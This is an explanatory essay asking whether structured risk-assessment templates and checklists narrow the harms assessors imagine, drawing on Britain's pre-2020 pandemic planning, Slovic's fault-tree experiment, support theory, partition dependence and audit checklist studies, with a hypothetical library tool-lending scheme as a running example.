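# Whether Structured Risk Templates Narrow Which Harms Assessors Imagine

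## What is a risk template, and what would it mean for one to narrow imagination?

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what to do about it. Governments assess the risks of floods and epidemics, engineers assess chemical plants, and companies assess the software they sell. Most assessors fill in a template, which is a form that fixes in advance the questions or harm categories they must address. With a template, they don't have to rediscover what earlier assessors learned, and they can compare one assessment with the next. The worry is that assessors who use one overlook harms that are not on it, including some they would have found without it.

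### The wrong pandemic

Britain's planning before 2020 illustrates the worry that risk templates narrow imagination, and how hard it is to confirm. Hallett (2024), chair of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in the *Module 1 report* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's classified national risk assessment ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced.

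That assessment grouped related risks instead of trying to record every one, and it described each group with a single "reasonable worst case scenario". A scenario had to meet certain criteria, including a minimum likelihood, which in the 2014 and 2016 editions was a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. It also had to represent the consequences of its group well enough. The two scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an emerging disease other than influenza. The 2019 edition put deaths from the first at 820,000 and from the second at 200.

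So the form did include a new disease other than influenza, but not a version of it big enough to be a pandemic. Hallett calls this omission a fundamental error, because two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

There is evidence for blaming the judgement of the people who filled in the form, and also for blaming the form itself. The evidence against the form begins with its use of one scenario per group, which left no natural place for a second and larger emerging disease, and officials assumed that influenza could stand for pandemics in general. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2021 and recommended a range of scenarios for every risk.

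But nothing on the form required anyone to write "200". The health department took the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 as its only basis for the emerging disease scenario, even though its own expert committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of such a disease. Experts throughout the Western world were also advising that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, so a panel with a blank sheet of paper might well have written down influenza too. Hallett criticises the single scenario and the reliance on SARS alike. Nobody had made a second assessment without the form, and without one the two explanations cannot be pulled apart. (The 2022 edition has more general pandemic scenarios, and the UK government reports that it has since brought more external challenge into the process.)

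### Steps and forms

Most risk assessments follow the same few steps. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, publishes a general guide to the techniques. Malaysia's national standards body has adopted two editions of it without technical change: the 2009 edition as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) and the 2019 edition as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021). In outline, the assessor

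1. identifies what can happen and why;
2. estimates the consequences and the probability, allowing for any safeguards already in place;
3. decides whether the risk is tolerable and, if it is not, treats it by changing something;
4. records the result, often as a row in a risk register.

The guide counts treatment as a separate activity that follows the assessment, but most forms have a column for it. The order of the steps matters because a harm that nobody identifies in the first step gets no row on the form, so nobody estimates its probability or decides how to treat it.

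Templates differ a good deal in how much they fix. Suppose a public library plans to lend out power tools and wants to know what could go wrong. Its form might contain any of these lines:

| Kind of template | What the form fixes | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Specific items to tick, answer or rule out | ☐ Worn blade injures a borrower |
| Category headings | Broad classes of harm | Legal: ________ |
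| Guide words | General prompts for use on each part of the system | Return of tools, "late": what follows? |
| Open questions | The topic and little else | What could go wrong, and for whom? |

A real checklist looks much like the first row. *Information risk checklist* (Hinson, 2023), written for information security managers, has a box beside "Evasion or disabling of access controls". Hinson also warns users that the list is incomplete and urges them to get creative, which many forms don't do. Category headings usually come from a harm taxonomy, which sorts harms into named classes. One common set is PESTLE, whose first four letters stand for political, economic, social and technological.

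A checklist contains only harms that somebody has already imagined, whereas guide words produce prompts without anyone having to think of a particular harm first. In HAZOP, a method engineers first developed for chemical plants, a team applies a short set of words to each part of a design. The 2019 edition gives nine basic ones: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early and late. If the library's scheme has five stages, the nine words produce 45 prompts, though some will be meaningless, such as "reverse" applied to a membership form.

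The guide's 2009 edition, in the text from Standards Malaysia, says that checklists "tend to inhibit imagination in the identification of risks". It also says that they help keep common problems from being forgotten, and recommends using them last, as a check after a more imaginative technique. The checklist section of the 2019 edition omits the phrase about imagination, but that edition, also in the text from Standards Malaysia, still warns that predefined categories direct thinking along particular lines and that important aspects of risk might be missed. It adds that general prompts usually encourage more creativity than specific ones, and that a structured technique is likely to be more comprehensive than an unstructured workshop.

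Those positions are compatible, as the arithmetic below shows. They rest more on practitioners' experience than on experimental results. The 2019 edition's section on checklists refers readers to two books on classification and a German engineering guideline on cost estimation.

### Where a harm can get lost

From here on, "narrowing" means that using a template causes assessors to miss harms it doesn't list. This can happen in three places.

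In the first case, the harm never comes to the assessor's mind, either because the listed items hold their attention or because working through them uses up the time. The library's staff tick off blades, cables and missing goggles, and no one considers that a borrowed angle grinder could be used to steal bicycles.

In other cases the assessor thinks of the harm but gives it too little weight. Many forms end with a residual category, such as "all other problems", for everything the form does not name. That category may include a dozen distinct harms, but an assessor who sees a single line may give it no more weight than any other line. An experiment on the ways a car can fail to start, which the next section describes, tested this directly. Something similar may have happened in Wales. The Welsh Government's 2019 corporate risk register covered every type of civil emergency with the phrase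 "disruption event" and gave pandemic influenza no specific consideration. The government's most senior official later admitted to Hallett's inquiry that the risks had been too generalised and that, in hindsight, the scores should have been higher. This evidence is consistent with the broad label having caused the low scores, though it is unclear whether it did.

Third, a template can narrow what gets written down. An assessor may think of a harm and judge it correctly, but leave it out because no box fits. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Hammond that many risks are interconnected and can amplify one another, and that the national method did not capture this well enough. The method dealt essentially with one emergency at a time, so the assessment had no good place for these interactions even though they were recognised at a senior level.

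A finished form will rarely show whether assessors failed to imagine a harm or imagined it and left it out. For example, in April 2022 a government board noted that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of lockdowns, although lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Perhaps no one before 2020 had imagined a legally enforced order to stay at home. But the 2019 pandemic scenario also stated that it left out response measures because their effect was difficult to predict, so an official who did foresee the economic damage would have had reason to think it belonged somewhere else.

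Adding a box to the template may be enough if assessors have a harm in mind and lack only a place to write it, but it won't help with a harm that never occurred to them.

### Compared with what?

A harm that a form missed is, on its own, a poor argument against forms, because people without forms miss harms too, often many of them. They forget routine dangers and dwell on recent events. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, Emmons, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2018) offer aerospace project teams a checklist as a remedy for bias.

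To say that the form narrows imagination is therefore to say that an assessment made with it differs from an assessment of the same thing made without it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the library's scheme actually has 20 harms and the form lists 12 of them.

| | Harms present | Found without a form | Found with a form, narrowing | Found with a form, no narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on the form | 12 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
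| Not listed | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Coverage | | 45% | 60% | 70% |

Coverage is the share of the hazards present that an assessment identifies. In the narrowing column, it rises from 45% to 60%, while the number of unlisted harms found drops by half. Whether the form counts as a success depends on whether the reader cares more about total finds or about harms the form doesn't list. A structured method can therefore be more comprehensive overall and still lead people to overlook harms it doesn't list.

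Which of the two is right depends on how bad the unlisted harms are. In the narrowing column, assessors using the form identify five more listed harms and two fewer unlisted ones. If an unlisted harm matters *w* times as much as a listed one, the net gain is 5 − 2*w*, which becomes a loss once *w* exceeds 2.5. For a mature activity, where the list already contains the worst accidents, *w* is probably low. There is less reason to assume this for a new technology, because the accidents that would inform the list haven't happened yet.

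In the last column, the form causes no narrowing. Assessors find the same four unlisted harms as people without the form, but they also find more of the listed ones. Listed harms therefore make up ten of their 14 finds (71%), against five of nine (56%) for people without the form. A high share of listed harms does not by itself show narrowing, because a form that simply helps people remember listed harms would also produce it. To detect narrowing, one has to count the unlisted harms.

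### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test is to give two groups the same case and the same amount of time, assign the form to one of them at random, and compare how many unlisted harms each group finds. If the group with the form finds fewer, that would be evidence of narrowing, while finding as many or more would be evidence against it. It could find more because a line about worn blades might remind somebody of worn cables. If the gap closes when both groups have much more time, the form was reducing the count more by taking up time than by constraining thought. That would still be narrowing, but a longer meeting could fix it.

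A sharper test uses two forms that are identical except that one omits a single item, such as "worn blade." Assessors with the shorter form will presumably report worn blades less often than those with the full list, which would show only that the item was useful. If they also report worn blades less often than people with no form, the rest of the list is making them less likely to identify that hazard.

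Neither design distinguishes a harm that nobody thought of from one that nobody wrote down. Free listing helps, because assessors write down every harm they can think of before they see the form. If a harm is in that list but not in the finished document, assessors thought of it but left it out. Interviews afterwards can also help, but they are less reliable because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having seen it coming. To measure weight, researchers can compare the probability that assessors give to "all other problems" as a single line with the total they give when those problems are listed separately.

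Much of the available evidence consists of finished documents with no comparison group, so it supports weaker conclusions. If a harm occurred that no one's form included, the assessment missed something, but assessors working without a template might have missed it too. The omission is stronger evidence that the template narrowed imagination if people outside the process had named the harm beforehand, or if assessments of similar projects under a different form included it. Vallance's 2019 letter about interconnected risks is close to the first kind of evidence, though it described a gap in the method rather than a particular harm. For a coronavirus pandemic, the useful evidence would have been a list of harms that the health department's own experts wrote unprompted around 2018, before they saw the two scenarios.

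## What does a supplied list do to what people think of?

The best-known experiment on incomplete lists of causes concerns cars that won't start. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published it in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They studied fault trees, the branching diagrams engineers use to show how a system such as a nuclear waste store could fail. Whoever draws a fault tree has to decide which branches to include, and the psychologists wanted to know whether readers would allow for the ones left out.

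### A car that fails to start

College students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and delay a trip. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch, and their answers had to add up to 100.

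Two further groups saw "pruned" trees, each with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Cars don't stop having ignition trouble because someone has deleted the ignition branch, so the share for "all other problems" should have grown by as much as the missing branches were worth. These are the average answers, in percent:

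| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | |
| Starting system | 19.5 | | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | |
| Mischief | 5.1 | | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

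The group in the middle column assigned 14% to "all other problems" when it should have assigned 46.8%. It gave the difference to the branches it could see, which raised the battery's share from about a quarter to well over 40%.

These students allowed little for the gaps. If they had ignored starting, ignition and mischief problems and scaled up the remaining shares to fill 100%, "all other problems" would have received 12.8% (7.8 ÷ 61.1) and the battery 43.2% (26.4 ÷ 61.1). The actual averages were 14.0% and 43.2%. The other pruned group did slightly better, giving "all other problems" 22.7%, compared with the 16.7% that would have resulted from ignoring the missing branches.

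Slovic and his coauthors also ran the experiment on professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group assigned 21.5% to "all other problems" when it should have assigned 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. Mechanics who ignored the missing branches entirely would have assigned only 9.7%, so the group made about a third of the needed correction, whereas students who saw the same tree made about 4% of it. The exact fraction means little with so few mechanics, but expertise does seem to have helped, even though the mechanics still gave the residual category only about half the weight it should have had.

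Two other results from this research matter for the design of forms. In a second study, which replicated the first, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall likelihood that a car would fail to start. A short list may therefore make the whole activity look safer, as well as distort comparisons between harms. When the psychologists presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to it. The amount of detail under a heading made little difference by comparison, and people who saw only the heading judged the branch about as troublesome as people who saw all its causes.

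The experiment measured how much weight people gave to causes missing from the tree, not whether they could think of them. A student who wrote "14" beside "all other problems" might have named a faulty starter motor at once if asked. No group worked without a tree, so the study can't show that a pruned tree is worse than no tree at all. The "right" answer came from the judgements of people with the full tree, not from repair records. Those judgements were uncertain, since with the full tree, mechanics blamed the ignition system for 24.8% of failures and students blamed it for 14.4%.

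Within those limits, the result is strong. People assigned far too small a share to the category for everything the tree left out, even though they had been warned that the tree was probably incomplete.

### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Slovic and his coauthors attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" makes people think of flat spark plugs and damp leads, while "all other problems" brings nothing in particular to mind, so it seems rarer than it is. If they are right, the weighting error begins with a failure to think of things, though the experiment didn't observe that failure directly.

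There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the categories may be ambiguous. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable can file it under the battery or the starting system, and if the starting system isn't on the tree, the battery is a reasonable place for it. That person has moved the cause to another heading, not forgotten it. Second, people may trust whoever drew the tree. The instructions described the named branches as "major deficiencies", so a reader might sensibly infer that anything the experts hadn't named was minor. If so, giving "all other problems" a small share would be a fair reading of the form, and the remedy would be to state more clearly how the list was compiled.

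Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tried to separate the effects of trust, availability and ambiguity. They varied the credibility of the cover story behind the tree to test trust. They had people generate causes of the fault as a separate task to isolate availability, and they assessed ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should contain, but the study traced none of the underestimation to credibility. Ambiguity contributed where the tree's designer could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Availability was the broader problem, which Russo and Kolzow regard as a threat to likelihood estimates in general.

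This is fairly bad news for risk templates. If misplaced trust had been the cause, a sentence at the top of the form might have fixed it. Ambiguity is less worrying than it sounds, because a harm under the wrong heading is still on the form, though somebody may assign it to the wrong team. A lack of available examples is harder to deal with, because the assessor doesn't sense that anything is missing.

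### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a more general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory an event has one probability, however anyone describes it. Support theory attaches probability to descriptions instead, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is a non-negative number standing for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than its alternative *B* is

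*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

To explain the car experiment, the theory must also assume that support increases when an implicit description is replaced with an explicit one, which is called "unpacking". As Brenner and Koehler put it in later work on the theory, an explicit disjunction lists its components and an implicit one does not. "Theft, fire or a dispute over noise" is explicit, while "all other problems" is implicit. The list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had in mind more vivid, so support can increase without new evidence about the world.

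Suppose the form for the library's tool-lending scheme asks what the next serious incident will be and offers two lines, "injury to a borrower" and "all other problems". An assessor sees support of 6 for the first and 2 for the second. (The numbers are invented and only their ratio matters.) The judged probability of "all other problems" is 2 ÷ (6 + 2), or 25%.

Now let the form unpack the residual category into four lines:

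- theft with a borrowed angle grinder, with support of 1.5;
- fire from a battery charger, also 1.5;
- a dispute over noise, 1;
- anything else, 1.

Together these have support of 5, so the probability that the next incident is something other than an injury rises to 5 ÷ (6 + 5), or 45%, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about the library.

Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the form divides "injury to a borrower" into cuts, electric shocks and eye injuries, with supports of 4, 3 and 2, the injuries now have a total support of 9. "All other problems" still has 2, so its probability falls to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. This case is more troubling for template designers because making the list of injuries more specific removes nothing from the form and would usually count as an improvement, yet it reduces the weight given to unlisted harms.

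Experiments in *Support Theory* confirm that people judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked into specific cases, and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. These effects are weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. The students in the car experiment estimated frequencies, in delays per 100, so a risk form that asks for a probability might distort judgments more than the fault tree did.

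The equation implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities must add up to 100%. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports experiments in which they added up to more in some cases and less in others, and it revises the equation to allow for people treating the hypothesis they are asked about differently from its alternative. The revision changes how support is converted into a judged probability, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry about a vague category competing with specific ones.

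### Equal shares for every box

Decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve a failure of memory. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, they argue that a typical assessor starts by giving every category on the form the same probability, then adjusts for what they know, but not by enough. The final answers stay too close to equal shares, so they depend on how many categories the form lists. They call this effect partition dependence.

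The wording of a question can affect which possibilities people consider, even without a form. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, and start from a probability of one half. Someone asked which day will be hottest has seven possibilities and starts from one seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated and extended earlier experiments on such questions, supports this effect, called partition dependence, but finds it more dependent on context than expected.

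On the full car tree, each of the seven branches would start at about 14%, so "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the pruned tree would start at 57% between them. The pruned tree has only four branches, so "all other problems" starts at 25%, although it has to cover the missing branches too. This drop from 57% to 25% happens before anyone has thought about cars.

Fox and Clemen show that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully account for partition dependence. But partition dependence also appears unable to fully account for the original car experiment. A pull towards 25% can't lower an estimate below 25%, and the two groups of students gave "all other problems" 14.0% and 22.7%. Something else must have lowered those estimates, and the obvious candidate is that few other problems came to mind. Availability and partition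 dependence are probably both at work.

The availability and equal-shares explanations call for different changes to the form. If assessors underestimate harms because examples don't come to mind easily, the form should help them think of examples. If they divide probability equally among the listed categories, the designer should consider how many lines each kind of harm gets. In that case, a form with eleven lines for security and one for "social impact" will skew probabilities toward security, even when assessors can easily think of social impacts.

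### What knowledge does and doesn't fix

Expertise reduces both versions of the bias but does not eliminate them. In two of Fox and Clemen's five studies, partition dependence weakened as people's knowledge of the subject increased. In another, it appeared even among top experts in decision analysis, who work with probability professionally. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a similar result for pruned lists. People who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely for what was missing. The results for mechanics also fit this pattern.

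More surprisingly, in one experiment in the same paper, participants who generated more reasons for a failure before judging the categories gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than those who generated fewer. They had found the task harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. Two further experiments suggest that this happens mainly to people who know relatively little about the domain, and that people who know more go by the reasons they recalled and pay less attention to how hard it was to recall them.

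Support theory implies that thinking of more components should raise a category's weight, but the effort of producing them can lower it. A reader takes in the components on a form without that effort, whereas a novice who has to produce ten from scratch notices the strain by the seventh or eighth. A template that made new staff write down ten unlisted harms could therefore leave a longer record of such harms and a lower estimate of how likely they are. Whether this would happen in a risk assessment is a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a longer list from the assessor as proof that they take unlisted harms seriously.

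### From weighing causes to thinking of them

The main result in all of these experiments was a number attached to a category. Only tasks in which people produce the answers themselves can show whether a list changes what they think of, and psychologists have mostly studied such tasks outside risk assessment.

The simplest such task is recalling a list of words. In Norman Slamecka's *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall* (1968), people studied a list and then tried to remember it. Some got a blank sheet, while others got some of the words as cues and had to recall only the rest. People with cues generally recalled fewer of those remaining words than people with blank sheets did, even though one would expect words learned together to remind people of each other. Psychologists call this part-list cueing, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

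Part of the reason seems to be that the cues disrupt the order in which people would have searched their memory. Basden and Basden (1995), in *Some Tests of the Strategy Disruption Interpretation of Part-List Cuing Inhibition*, found that people tend to recall the missing words when the experimenter removes the cues and lets them try again. If something similar happens to an assessor who reads "worn blade, frayed cable" and then can't think of the other accidents they have seen, the loss is temporary. They could put the form aside and try again, or list the accidents they remember before opening it.

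The type of cue makes a great difference. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, gave school pupils lists of up to 48 words arranged in categories, such as types of weapon. Pupils who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than pupils who didn't, because they remembered at least one word from more of the categories. Both groups recalled about the same number of words from each category they remembered anything from.

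So specific items can make other items harder to think of, and category names can remind people of areas they would have skipped. This roughly matches the international guide's advice, in the previous section, that general prompts encourage more creativity than specific ones. But the pupils were given the name of every category on the list, whereas a risk template may have headings for only most kinds of harm. The memory experiments give no reason to think that the heading "Legal" would remind anybody of an unlisted harm such as noise.

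Imagining a harm also differs from remembering a word. In a word-list experiment, people recall words they saw a few minutes earlier, and the experimenter knows exactly how many there were. A library worker who recalls an accident from a previous job is doing something similar. But a worker who realizes that thieves might borrow an angle grinder is combining things they know into something they have never come across, and word-list experiments may be a poor guide to how people do that.

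Design experiments are closer to the task of imagining harms, because designers have to invent something. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, asked engineering students to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students also saw a sketch of an example design with known flaws. They produced about as many designs as the other students, but their designs had more of the example's features, including the flawed ones. The example coffee cup had a straw and a mouthpiece, and students who saw it drew these features more often than the others did, even though the instructions ruled out both. Professional engineers working on a medical device showed the same tendency.

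This experiment is useful here because the number of designs stayed the same while their variety fell, an effect that someone counting the rows in a risk register could miss completely. The comparison has limits, because a detailed drawing is much harder to ignore than a line of text, and a designer may copy a feature to save effort. In a risk template, the drawing probably resembles the worked example in the first row more than the list of headings.

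### When an unlisted answer is allowed

Surveys provide the clearest figures on how people answer when a form lists some answers and permits others. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One random group answered in their own words. The other heard four problems that people rarely mention and an explicit invitation to name a different one.

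| Problem | Open question | Four problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Pollution | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Legalised abortion | 0% | 8.4% |
| Energy shortage | 0% | 5.6% |
| Total for the four | 2.4% | 60.0% |

Almost everyone who was asked the open question gave an answer outside the four on the list. Only about 40% of those shown the list did, even though the question invited other answers. This resembles the result for "all other problems" on the car tree, except that here people chose an answer instead of dividing up percentages.

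The 60% figure can't be carried over to risk templates. Respondents could give only one answer, so anyone who chose schools couldn't also name unemployment or crime. A risk form usually has room for more than one. Respondents also had only a few seconds to answer, by telephone, and nothing depended on what they said. Some may have had a different problem in mind and settled for one on the list because that was easier. We can't tell from the survey how many did.

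Schuman and Scott ran a second comparison, and its result supports the opposite conclusion. They asked people for the most important national or world event or change of the previous 50 years. Fewer than 2% of those answering freely mentioned the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was one of five events on a list. Perhaps the open question led people to think of wars and assassinations, so a technology didn't seem like the right kind of answer until they saw one on the list. The list distorted opinion in both experiments if free answers are the standard. But risk assessment aims to find things that people would agree are important once they had thought of them, and by that standard the open question did badly on the computer. This makes it harder to treat people's unprompted answers as the truth that a template distorts.

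### Prompts that widen the range

Brainstorming research gives some direct evidence that structure can help people produce more ideas. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming*, Alan Dennis, Joseph Valacich and colleagues (1996) found that groups typing in ideas about a problem one part at a time produced more than groups working on the whole problem at once. A likely explanation is that a new heading prompts people to move on, whereas people left to themselves stay with one line of thought as long as it yields ideas and run out of time before they reach the others.

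The range of the prompts also matters. In *Cognitive Stimulation and Interference in Groups*, Bernard Nijstad, Wolfgang Stroebe and Hein Lodewijkx (2002) showed participants other people's ideas while they were producing their own. Seeing ideas from many categories led participants to cover more categories, while seeing ideas from only a few led them to go deeper into those few. Neither is obviously a failure, but a harm assessor whose form has twenty prompts about data security will probably think of another point about data security before one about noise.

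These results fit reasonably well with the memory experiments. Broad prompts that span the topic tend to help, while a cluster of specific ones tends to keep people thinking about the same things. But the results don't establish that category headings help people think of *unlisted* kinds of harm. Brainstorming studies usually count an idea whether or not it falls within the given categories, so a group can score well without going beyond them. Brainstormers also have an incentive to keep going, whereas an assessor with a deadline may feel free to stop after the last heading.

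### Numbers that are already on the form

Anchoring is a separate effect that can occur on the same page. People's estimates stay too close to a number they have seen, even when they know it refers to something else. Slovic and his coauthors asked two groups to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. They correctly told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000, and the other that electrocution kills about 1,000. The group given the smaller number made lower estimates for most causes, and the two groups' estimates differed by as much as a factor of five for some.

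Both groups saw the same causes, so the difference can't have come from which causes they thought of. An anchor changes how large people think a harm is, while a list changes which harms they consider and how they divide their attention among them. A template can do both, for instance with a sample row that reads "minor cuts, 3 per year". To find out which part is responsible, one would vary the number and the harm separately.

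Partition dependence falls somewhere between the two. In Fox and Clemen's explanation, people also start from a number and adjust too little, but that number comes from how many boxes the form has, not from a figure printed on it.

### The blank page has its own gaps

Research on how people judge everyday dangers suggests what an assessor without a form would get wrong. In studies described by Slovic and his coauthors, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. They overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated quiet ones, such as diabetes and emphysema. Their errors resembled the coverage in two American newspapers. The number of deaths people estimated for each cause had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number the papers reported, though the psychologists point out that readers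 could also influence what newspapers cover. A form with a heading for chronic disease would presumably have helped these people.

A list can also distort how people judge the harms it includes. Merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Slovic and his coauthors give the example of an engineer who explains all the improbable ways radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed and leaves the audience more worried than before. Each line of a template has some of this effect, so a remote harm with its own line may get more attention than a likely harm that isn't listed.

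The hardest case is a harm of a familiar kind that is larger than any that has happened. In the 1960s the geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains, and blamed much of the difficulty in improving flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". They treated the floods they remembered as an upper limit. The guide word "more" might have helped them by making them consider a higher river than they had ever seen. A form with the heading "flood" would not have, because they were already thinking about floods. British planners before 2020 similarly had a heading for emerging diseases, but they pictured another SARS under it.

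## When do checklists make assessors find more, and when less?

Researchers in auditing, software and construction have given professionals realistic cases from their own work, some with a list and some without. The results were mixed. Auditors with a list of warning signs judged a real fraud less likely, while auditors with a questionnaire about a company's controls found more weaknesses in them. Building crews identified far more hazards after they learned ten broad prompts. The results depend partly on whether the list included what people had to find, but the software experiments show that this can't be the whole explanation.

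### Warning signs that made a fraud look less likely

When auditors check a company's accounts, they also judge whether managers may have falsified them. To help, auditing standards list "red flags", such as a manager's bonus that depends on earnings. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, counts 25 red flags in one American standard and 42 in its replacement.

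Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. Auditors given a standard checklist of risk factors rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one, so their assessments were worse. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) reports a similar result from a 1989 experiment by Pincus, in which auditors who had to complete a red-flag questionnaire were less likely to identify a fraud case correctly.

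In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were keener to consult fraud specialists, so a checklist that lowers the rating might also keep a specialist out of the audit. Auditors who were given a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, also designed a less effective response to the fraud than those who had to write their own.

The task was about fraud, so the checklist can't have stopped these auditors from thinking of it. More likely it changed how they weighed the evidence. Psychologists have found that people make less extreme judgements when irrelevant details accompany the telling ones, which they call the dilution effect. Suppose a company shows four serious red flags. An auditor without a list thinks about those four, but one with a list of 25 also writes "no" 21 times, and those answers may feel like evidence of honesty. Many red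 flags are weak evidence anyway. In a 1986 study that Moyes describes, audit partners considered only a third of them significant predictors of fraud.

In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood tested this explanation with senior auditors. Irrelevant information lowered fraud ratings more among auditors who used a decision aid (a tool, such as a checklist or computer program, that structures a judgement) than among those who didn't. If dilution is the problem, a form with fewer irrelevant lines should reduce it. Murthy and Wheeler (2017) note in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance* that the US audit regulator already recommends questionnaires customised for each client over generic ones.

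### When the answer is a line on the form

In other audit experiments, lists helped. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau in which auditors with an internal control questionnaire identified more weaknesses than auditors without it. (Internal controls are routines that guard against error and theft, such as having one employee approve payments and another make them.) In a 1996 experiment by Bonner and colleagues, a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their probability estimates.

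Whether a checklist helps probably depends partly on whether the auditor is finding weak controls or judging fraud. If a questionnaire has a line about who approves payments, the answer "the same person who makes them" is itself a weakness, and the auditor only has to write it down. A red flag for fraud is only a clue, and a checklist doesn't help the auditor combine two dozen clues into one judgement. A 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues fits this explanation. Auditors with a checklist were no better at assessing the probability of management fraud than auditors without one, but auditors with a more advanced expert system were better at telling fraud from honest accounts.

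The questionnaire result doesn't settle whether lists cause narrowing, because the total can rise even when people find fewer unlisted items, as in the library example. Seow (2011) addressed this more directly in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*. Seow was concerned that users of a decision aid attend to the issues it prompts and neglect the rest, and examined whether software that restricts how people work through the prompts affects this. Seow concluded that the degree of restriction is an important part of the design, with consequences for items "not specifically prompted by the aid". This conclusion is more relevant to how to design a form than to whether to use one.

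### A checklist about something else

The clearest case of a list affecting a judgement it didn't cover comes from van Rinsum and colleagues. They asked 55 auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands to judge two accounting methods in a fictitious company's draft accounts. One made the current year's profit look smaller and the other larger. Both were aggressive, though neither explicitly broke the accounting standards.

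Half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, which the researchers had taken from one in real use. It had 14 items for one case and 11 for the other. The items covered only whether the accounts disclosed particular information, not whether the accounting method was sensible. So the checklist had no bearing on the auditors' next task, which was to rate how acceptable each method was on an eleven-point scale.

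| Accounting method | Average rating without the checklist | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers current profit | 4.21 | 6.22 |
| Raises current profit | 4.21 | 5.78 |

These differences are large, roughly one standard deviation. They were larger among auditors hired by the company's management than among those who answered to an independent audit committee. The auditors working for management were the strictest group without a checklist and the most lenient with one.

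Van Rinsum and colleagues offer two explanations. Auditors may rely too much on a decision aid and apply its clean result to matters it doesn't cover, or a completed checklist may help them justify the answer their client would like. The larger effect among auditors working for management supports the second explanation. The number of items an auditor marked as missing did not correlate with the rating, which counts against a simple version of the first. If a clean result reassured auditors, those who found gaps should have been stricter, so completing the list may have been enough to reassure them.

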